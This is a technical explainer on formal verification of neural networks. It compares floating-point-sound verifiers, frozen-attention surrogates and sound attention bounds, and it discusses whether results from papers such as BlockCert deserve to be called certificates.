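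The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and takes only milliseconds per input, but it certified nothing in float16. The theory excludes smooth activation functions such as tanh, whose rounding errors it doesn't cover, and leaves fused operations and specialised hardware for future work. Murray checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

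### Verifiers that model the arithmetic

A verifier can instead model the rounding in every operation. DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, widens its bounds at each step to allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that it is also sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

These allowances build up through the layers. On five image classifiers, Murray compared how much of each method's verified accuracy remained after accounting for float32 rounding. DeepPoly kept 99.6% on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70.0% on the other four, even though it was deliberately configured to undercount its rounding errors. Murray's method kept at least 98.3% on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10.

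The most direct option is to verify the program's source code, including its floating-point operations. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. The largest network in these tasks has 170,000 parameters, according to Murray. ESBMC, in its best configuration, gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but also 121 false reports of a violation. PeSCo wrongly reported that the property held in 10 to 27 tasks, depending on its configuration. A verifier therefore has to be correct and fast as well as model the arithmetic accurately.

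### Fixed-point and integer networks

A network can also use fixed-point numbers instead of floating-point numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines fixed-point numbers with b bits, f of them after the binary point, as the fractions n/2ᶠ, where n is an integer from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. With b = 8 and f = 4, these are the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375.

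Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so adding two of them is exact as long as the result stays in range, and the order of addition then doesn't matter. Products can still need rounding, but the error is at most half the spacing if the program rounds to the nearest value. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend quantized networks as one solution, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness.

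A certificate for a quantized network has to cover the rounded version. With four bits after the binary point, the weight 0.07 in the running example becomes 1/16, or 0.0625. When all inputs are 1, the fixed-point network outputs 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, while the original outputs −0.2.

### Checkable proofs

An error in the verifier can also produce a wrong "holds" verdict. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that verifying the verifiers themselves is impractical because they are too complex and too heavily optimised for speed. If a verifier instead produces a proof with each verdict, users only have to trust the much simpler program that checks the proof.

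Marabou's original proof checker is part of Marabou itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker, written in a language that let researchers both run the code and prove it correct. It was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. But Elboher and colleagues note that the proofs it checks can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because they mirror the verifier's case splits.

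A checked proof protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not against rounding in the deployed network. In the float16 example, a checker would correctly accept the proof that f is at least 0.0002, while the program outputs −0.0003. Protecting against both problems requires a checkable proof and a bound on the network's rounding error.

### Rounding compared with freezing

Rounding errors are usually far smaller than the gap from freezing part of a network. With inputs from −1 to 1, the float32 rounding error in the running example is at most about 0.0000008, while freezing the term −0.9m at zero gives a gap of up to 0.9, about a million times larger.

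Similarly, in the neural operator study, the exact matrix differed from the Fourier code by less than 10⁻¹⁵ on random inputs, while freezing changed the growth in mass by more than 0.03 on the one spurious counterexample.

Random inputs may miss the worst case of either the surrogate's error or the original network's rounding error, so both need a proven bound. If the surrogate's output is always within δ of the original's, and rounding changes the original's output by at most E, a proof about the surrogate carries over to the deployed network when the proof's margin is at least δ + E.

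In the running example with inputs between −0.453 and 0.453, the frozen surrogate has a margin of 0.4094. Subtracting 0.4077 to account for freezing leaves 0.0017. This is far larger than E in float32, which is about 0.0000005, but smaller than E in float16, which is about 0.0043, so the proof does not carry over to float16.

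## What do surrogate certificates for transformers establish?

So far, surrogate certificates for language models with a billion or more parameters either record how closely the surrogate matched the original on chosen inputs or bound an average loss. Proofs that cover every input in a region exist for small networks, such as single attention heads and image classifiers with one transformer block. Attention, which moves information between tokens, is a large part of what makes such proofs difficult.

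### Why attention is hard to encode

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention head updates one token with information from others. It computes a query q from the token it is updating, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from every token j that it can read:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d, aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₗ e^(sₗ), output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

The score sⱼ measures how well a key matches the query, and d is the length of the key and query lists. The softmax, in the middle, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The output is the average of the values, weighted by this pattern.

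A ReLU splits into two linear cases, but the exponentials and division in the softmax can't be split into any finite number of them. An attention head also multiplies the query by each key and each attention weight by its value. Both factors in these products depend on the input, whereas in a ReLU network a solver only multiplies unknowns by constants. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) replaces the softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces, and finds that the products alone are still a major obstacle to scaling. Layer normalisation, which divides a token's numbers by a measure of their spread, also makes verification harder.

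Freezing the attention pattern, which means replacing the weights aⱼ with constants, removes both difficulties. The output becomes a weighted sum of the values with fixed weights, and the solver's problem no longer includes the scores.

As with the frozen neural operators, a property proved for the frozen model may not hold for the original. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with values 1 and −1, and their scores are 1 + 2x and 0, where x lies between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.46. If the weights are frozen at these values, the model outputs 0.46 for every x, and a solver will prove that its output is always positive. In the original model, the scores at x = −1 are −1 and 0, so the two weights swap and the output is −0.46.

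### Frozen attention as an explanation of one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic freeze attention for another purpose, to explain how a language model arrives at its answer to a particular prompt. They replace the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the ordinary layers between attention layers) with a trained substitute built from features that people can interpret. They then hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original computed on that prompt, and add a correction for the substitute's errors.

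The resulting surrogate reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly. With the attention frozen, the features affect one another linearly, so researchers can calculate each one's contribution and draw the contributions as a graph.

They offer these graphs as hypotheses about the model's mechanism and test them by changing features inside the original model. They do not claim to prove anything about other prompts, which give different attention patterns and therefore different frozen models. They list the frozen attention as a limitation because the graph does not show why a head attended where it did.

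### BlockCert: errors recorded on a few prompts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) does use the word "certificate". A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing attention and an MLP. Andric's tool copies a block into an explicit format, runs the copy and the original on the same recorded inputs, and stores the differences in a file.

The copy has the same architecture and weights as the original block. Andric did not prune or retrain it, and attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between the two programs. So this surrogate is closer to a second implementation than to a simplification.

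The certificate file contains the largest error, the average error and three coverage figures. Activation coverage is the share of tokens on which the error stays below a tolerance such as 0.01. Path coverage is the share of tokens on which yes-or-no decisions, such as which tokens a head is allowed to read, match exactly. Loss coverage is the share of the model's prediction loss that comes from tokens whose loss hardly changes. Path coverage does not affect whether a block is certified. For the larger models, a block is typically certified if activation coverage is at least 94% and loss coverage is at least 90%. The error in such a block may therefore exceed the tolerance on up to 6% of the tokens that Andric tested.

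The guarantee covers very few inputs. For the first block of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, Andric used two prompts. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Andric copied all 22 blocks and used a "stress" set of ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. A TinyLlama assembled entirely from copied blocks predicted these prompts as well as the original, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) that differed by about 0.00006. For Llama-3.2-3B, Andric copied three blocks.

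Anyone with the files can check the link between the surrogate and the original model. A small program uses digital fingerprints to confirm that the weights are the recorded ones, then repeats the runs and compares the errors with those recorded. This protects against mistakes and false reporting, but it only repeats the same prompts. Andric calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and says they give no information about unseen inputs.

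*BlockCert* also contains a real theorem, which Andric proved in the proof assistant Lean. Suppose that each copied block i differs from its original by at most εᵢ on every input, and that Lᵢ is a Lipschitz constant for both. Then the outputs of the two complete models, with blocks numbered from 0 to n − 1, differ by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ × Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × Lₙ₋₁.

An error in one block passes through every later block, and each can magnify it by up to its Lipschitz constant. If the premises held, the sum of these magnified errors could serve as the gap δ in the margin rule.

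The theorem's assumptions have not been shown to hold for TinyLlama. The errors εᵢ were recorded on the prompts, but the theorem requires a bound for every input. The Lipschitz constants depend partly on bounds that Andric certified only within a small ball of inputs, and they range from 160,000 to 600,000 for the five blocks in the published table. Multiplying block 0's recorded error of 0.002 by the constants of just the other four blocks gives about 6 × 10¹⁸, while the largest error Andric observed anywhere in the assembled model was 2.13. So the theorem doesn't yet connect the recorded errors to a useful guarantee.

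### A program checked against a circuit

Somani studies a small part of a model called a circuit, which is a set of connections that seems to carry out one task when all other connections are set to zero. One task is closing a quotation. The circuit receives text with an open quotation mark, and its choice is whichever mark, single or double, it scores higher as the next one. Somani tries to prove that a short program, built from parts such as counters and switches, always makes the same choice as the circuit.

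If a solver can't handle the circuit's attention, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit and gives the solver that network instead. A proof then reaches the full model only through three links, each of which has to hold on every input in a finite set D:

1. The circuit makes the same choice as the full model.
2. The small ReLU network makes the same choice as the circuit.
3. The program makes the same choice as the small ReLU network.

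The solver proves or refutes the third link. The second needs no solver if D is small enough to run both networks on every input in it. Testing every input is a proof for D, unlike tests on the infinite regions discussed so far. Testing only a sample of D gives an estimate of the second link.

Somani tried this on two tasks.

| Task | Program's agreement with the task examples | Result over all of D |
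|---|---|---|
| Tracking quotation marks | 100% | refuted, with a counterexample |
| Counting brackets | 100% | proven equivalent |

The quotation program had passed every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token input on which it differed from the circuit and the ReLU network. The input was a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program output a double mark, while the circuit and the ReLU network output a single one. No other program of the permitted forms was equivalent to the circuit. For brackets, the program, the ReLU network and the circuit agreed on every input in D.

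These results cover the second and third links. The first link depends on the method used to extract the circuit. If that method selects connections to solve the task well rather than to match the model, the circuit may be right where the model is wrong, and Somani advises against calling such a circuit faithful. The bracket proof therefore concerns the circuit's choice between two tokens on short inputs of a fixed kind.

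Somani also encoded circuits directly, without a surrogate, from a transformer that had about 8,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and sparsemax and other components chosen to suit a solver. The solver proved every property tried for two circuits, on 128 inputs each. Somani points out that running all 128 inputs would have established most of these results. The exception is a proof that the circuit's choice stays the same under every small change to its last internal state, since there are infinitely many such changes.

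A model of GPT-2's size trained successfully with the same components, though its perplexity on a standard test rose from 53.0 to 62.1. Verifying its circuits directly was still intractable.

Somani acknowledges several limitations. The proofs don't cover longer inputs or the rest of the vocabulary, and they apply to exact arithmetic rather than the running program. A person has to supply the set D, the candidate tokens and the kinds of program to try, so the method doesn't discover what a circuit does. If the search finds no equivalent program, that rules out only the kinds of program it included.

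In a later version of the paper, Somani replaces some of GPT-2's attention with a symbolic program and adjusts the weights around it. The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three connections. Proving its properties on 1,280 prompts took about 67 seconds. Because the program is part of the model that runs, the proof applies directly to the circuit in the altered model, without a surrogate. Somani writes that it does not verify unmodified GPT-2.

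### Sparse autoencoders: a bound on average loss

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers study these features in the hope of learning what the model represents, but the reconstruction is never exact. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) ask how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the original state.

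Their surrogate is the language model with the state at one layer replaced by its reconstruction from the features. The certificate is an upper limit on the original model's average loss, in bits per token, on text drawn from the same source as the test data. It adds up four terms:

- the surrogate's average loss on the test sequences, when it uses only features seen in an earlier calibration run
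- the average difference between the original's loss and the surrogate's loss
- a penalty for test sequences that need features absent from the calibration run
- an allowance for having tested only a finite number of sequences

For the 30th layer of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 test sequences, these come to 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75, or about 7.92 bits after accounting for rounding. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound informative, or "non-vacuous", if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

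By this standard, the method gave informative bounds for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but the choice of layer made a large difference in Llama. The last column below refers to a stricter version of the certificate, which also holds for every other set of features of the same size.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Surrogate's loss | Average difference from the original's loss | Same most likely token | Test sequences before the bound was informative |
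|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 0.8% | never |
| 12 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 14.7% | never |
| 16 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 18.1% | never |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

At layers 4 to 16, the first three terms alone exceed 16.97 bits, so no amount of test data would help. The problem comes partly from poorer reconstructions and partly from the later layers, which magnify the errors.

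Being "informative" is a weak requirement for a bound. At layer 20 the bound eventually meets it, although the surrogate and the original disagree on the most likely next token almost two-thirds of the time. The original's measured loss is only about 5.3 bits, so even a poor surrogate can give a bound below 16.97 bits.

Unlike *BlockCert*, this method gives a guarantee about the original model beyond the inputs tested. The guarantee is statistical, like the sampled bounds discussed earlier, and applies to an average, so the model may still predict very badly on particular prompts. The method also mixes the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess before calculating the loss, which keeps the loss finite.

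As Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge, such a guarantee doesn't require the surrogate, and testing the original on the same 10,000 sequences gives a limit of 5.50 bits, far better than 7.92. The looser bound is meant to test the autoencoder. If the bound is informative, the features have preserved at least some of the model's predictive ability. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal add that it provides no evidence about whether a feature means what its label suggests.

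### Containing every attention pattern

Sound methods let the attention pattern vary with the input. They bound each attention score over the input region, then allow every pattern that scores in those ranges could produce. This over-approximates the original model's behavior, so any property proved this way also holds for the original.

Once the verifier has the score ranges, it needs the lowest possible value of Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ measures how token j's value affects the property. Earlier verifiers replaced the softmax with a looser function at this step. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve it exactly, in three steps:

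1. Sort the tokens by cⱼ, lowest first.
2. Give the first m tokens their highest allowed score and the rest their lowest.
3. Compute the weighted average for every m from 0 to the number of tokens, and keep the smallest result.

This works because raising a single score moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs with each score at one end of its range. The average is smallest when tokens with low cⱼ get as much weight as possible.

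For example, take three tokens with c = −1, 0 and 2, whose scores can each vary between 0 and 1. Setting every score to one end of its range gives eight combinations, but the method only has to check four candidates. They give 0.33, −0.15, −0.11 and 0.33, so the lowest possible value is −0.15. With 100 tokens, the method checks 101 candidates instead of about 10³⁰.

On the two-token head from before, with x between −0.4 and 0.4, the first score is at least 0.2 and the first weight at least 0.55. The output is therefore at least 0.10, which proves it is positive. With x between −1 and 1, the method gives a lower bound of −0.46, so it issues no certificate. Freezing the attention pattern at x = 0 gave 0.46 in both cases.

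Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN, a bound-propagation method, and tried it on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens.

| Classifier | Largest change per pixel | Certified by CROWN | Certified with the exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
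| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Clothing, one complete block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The first four rows cover only images the classifier gets right, while the last covers all images, 70.8% of which the classifier gets right. The gains are large with two classes, but most images in the harder tasks remain uncertified. Every model in these tests has a single block, whereas language models have dozens. The proof of soundness assumes real-valued arithmetic, but the reported runs used ordinary floating point.

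### Where a head looks and what it reads

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better using only the score ranges and the coefficients cⱼ. Any improvement has to use the connection between scores and values, which both depend on the same input.

The two-token head shows how bounding weights and values separately can lose precision. Let x again lie between −0.4 and 0.4, but change the first token's value from 1 to 1 − x. This value is lowest, at 0.6, when x = 0.4, while the token's weight is lowest, at 0.55, when x = −0.4. A method that bounds them separately combines these two minimums into a lower bound of 0.55 × 0.6 − 0.45 = −0.12, so it can't prove that the output is positive. No input produces both minimums at once, and the output's true minimum is about 0.32.

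*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this problem for one head at a time. Its simpler certificate uses a set that contains every attention pattern allowed by the score ranges, and has the weakness just described. The second certificate treats each product of a weight and an input change as a separate unknown, with constraints that tie it to the weight and the input. This restores much of the lost connection. When the allowed change is halved, the head's output can move about half as far, but the second certificate's error bound falls to about a quarter. Its error bound therefore shrinks relative to the possible output change as the region gets smaller, which is not guaranteed for the simpler certificate.

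Ataei also shows that with a fixed query, an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case, softmax included, for common kinds of input region. The same is possible for any query if each token comes from an explicit list, such as the synonyms of a word. But if the query and a key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard with only two tokens. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an error within 1/200 of the output's range on every such head whose scores vary by a moderate amount, so any efficient sound method will give loose certificates for some heads.

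On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the second certificate was tighter than two standard bound-propagation methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds are sound for the trained heads, but each covers only one direction in a single head's output, under small changes to that head's input. They don't bound how changing a word in the prompt affects GPT-2's answer. Expressing a head's effect as a change in the relative scores of two possible next words also requires freezing the scale of the final layer normalisation, so the result again applies to a surrogate.

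### Explanations that lead to proofs about the original

An explanation of how a network works can also guide a proof about the network itself. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes two examples. Gross and colleagues use such an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. This kind of agreement is the first of Somani's three links.

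The first approach is called "compact proofs". Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. Checking every input takes 16,777,216 runs. Suppose researchers notice that the model's attention head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies whatever it attends to. If the order of the numbers doesn't affect the scores, each score depends only on the number in the query position and the number being read, so there are 4,096 scores to compute. These can be used to prove a minimum weight that the largest number must receive, and to check whether that is always enough to produce the right output.

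The proof uses the explanation to choose which quantities to compute, but it computes them all from the original model's weights. If the explanation is wrong and some smaller number gets a higher score than a larger one, the proof will establish a lower accuracy or nothing at all, but it won't certify a false claim. Freezing the attention pattern doesn't give this protection, because the solver then relies on the explanation's simplification without checking it.

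According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, both approaches currently work only on small models because the proof techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

### Should these results be called certificates?

Supporters of surrogate methods can point to the size of the models studied. Andric works with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal with one of 8 billion. The sound results are for single heads and one-block classifiers, and there is currently no sound proof about a whole network with billions of parameters. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that guarantees for large language models usually concern something other than the network's worst case, such as a filter placed around the model, a distribution of prompts, or a monitor that watches its actions.

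The surrogate results are also useful in themselves. Somani's quotation program agreed with every example, so it would probably have passed as a correct explanation if the solver had not refuted it. Anyone can replay the solver's counterexample on the circuit. *BlockCert*'s files let an outsider repeat an experiment exactly, which is uncommon in research on the internal mechanisms of language models. All three papers describe their limits accurately, and Somani puts "bounded, projected, and circuit-level" in the abstract.

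The objection is to *BlockCert*'s use of the word "certificate". In the verification literature, a certificate covers every input in a region, and Ataei defines it as a number that the worst case provably cannot exceed. *BlockCert* claims in its abstract that its certificates "bound approximation error", but the bound holds only for the recorded prompts. A reader who knows the usual meaning will think the result is much stronger than it is.

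Another of Andric's experiments shows how much the two meanings can differ. Andric weakened one MLP in TinyLlama to make the model refuse harmful requests more often, and refusals, counted by keyword search, rose from 0 to 3 out of 12. The "edit certificate" that records this result is accurate and reproducible, but the edited model still failed to refuse nine of the twelve requests.

The objection doesn't weaken the evidence, and Andric could use a plainer name such as "replay record" without giving up any claim. Keeping the original word is easier to justify for Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, who prove a bound that applies to the original model, and for Somani's bracket program, which was checked on every input in its domain. Even in these cases, readers can't tell from "certified" alone that the first result is an average and the second is about a circuit.
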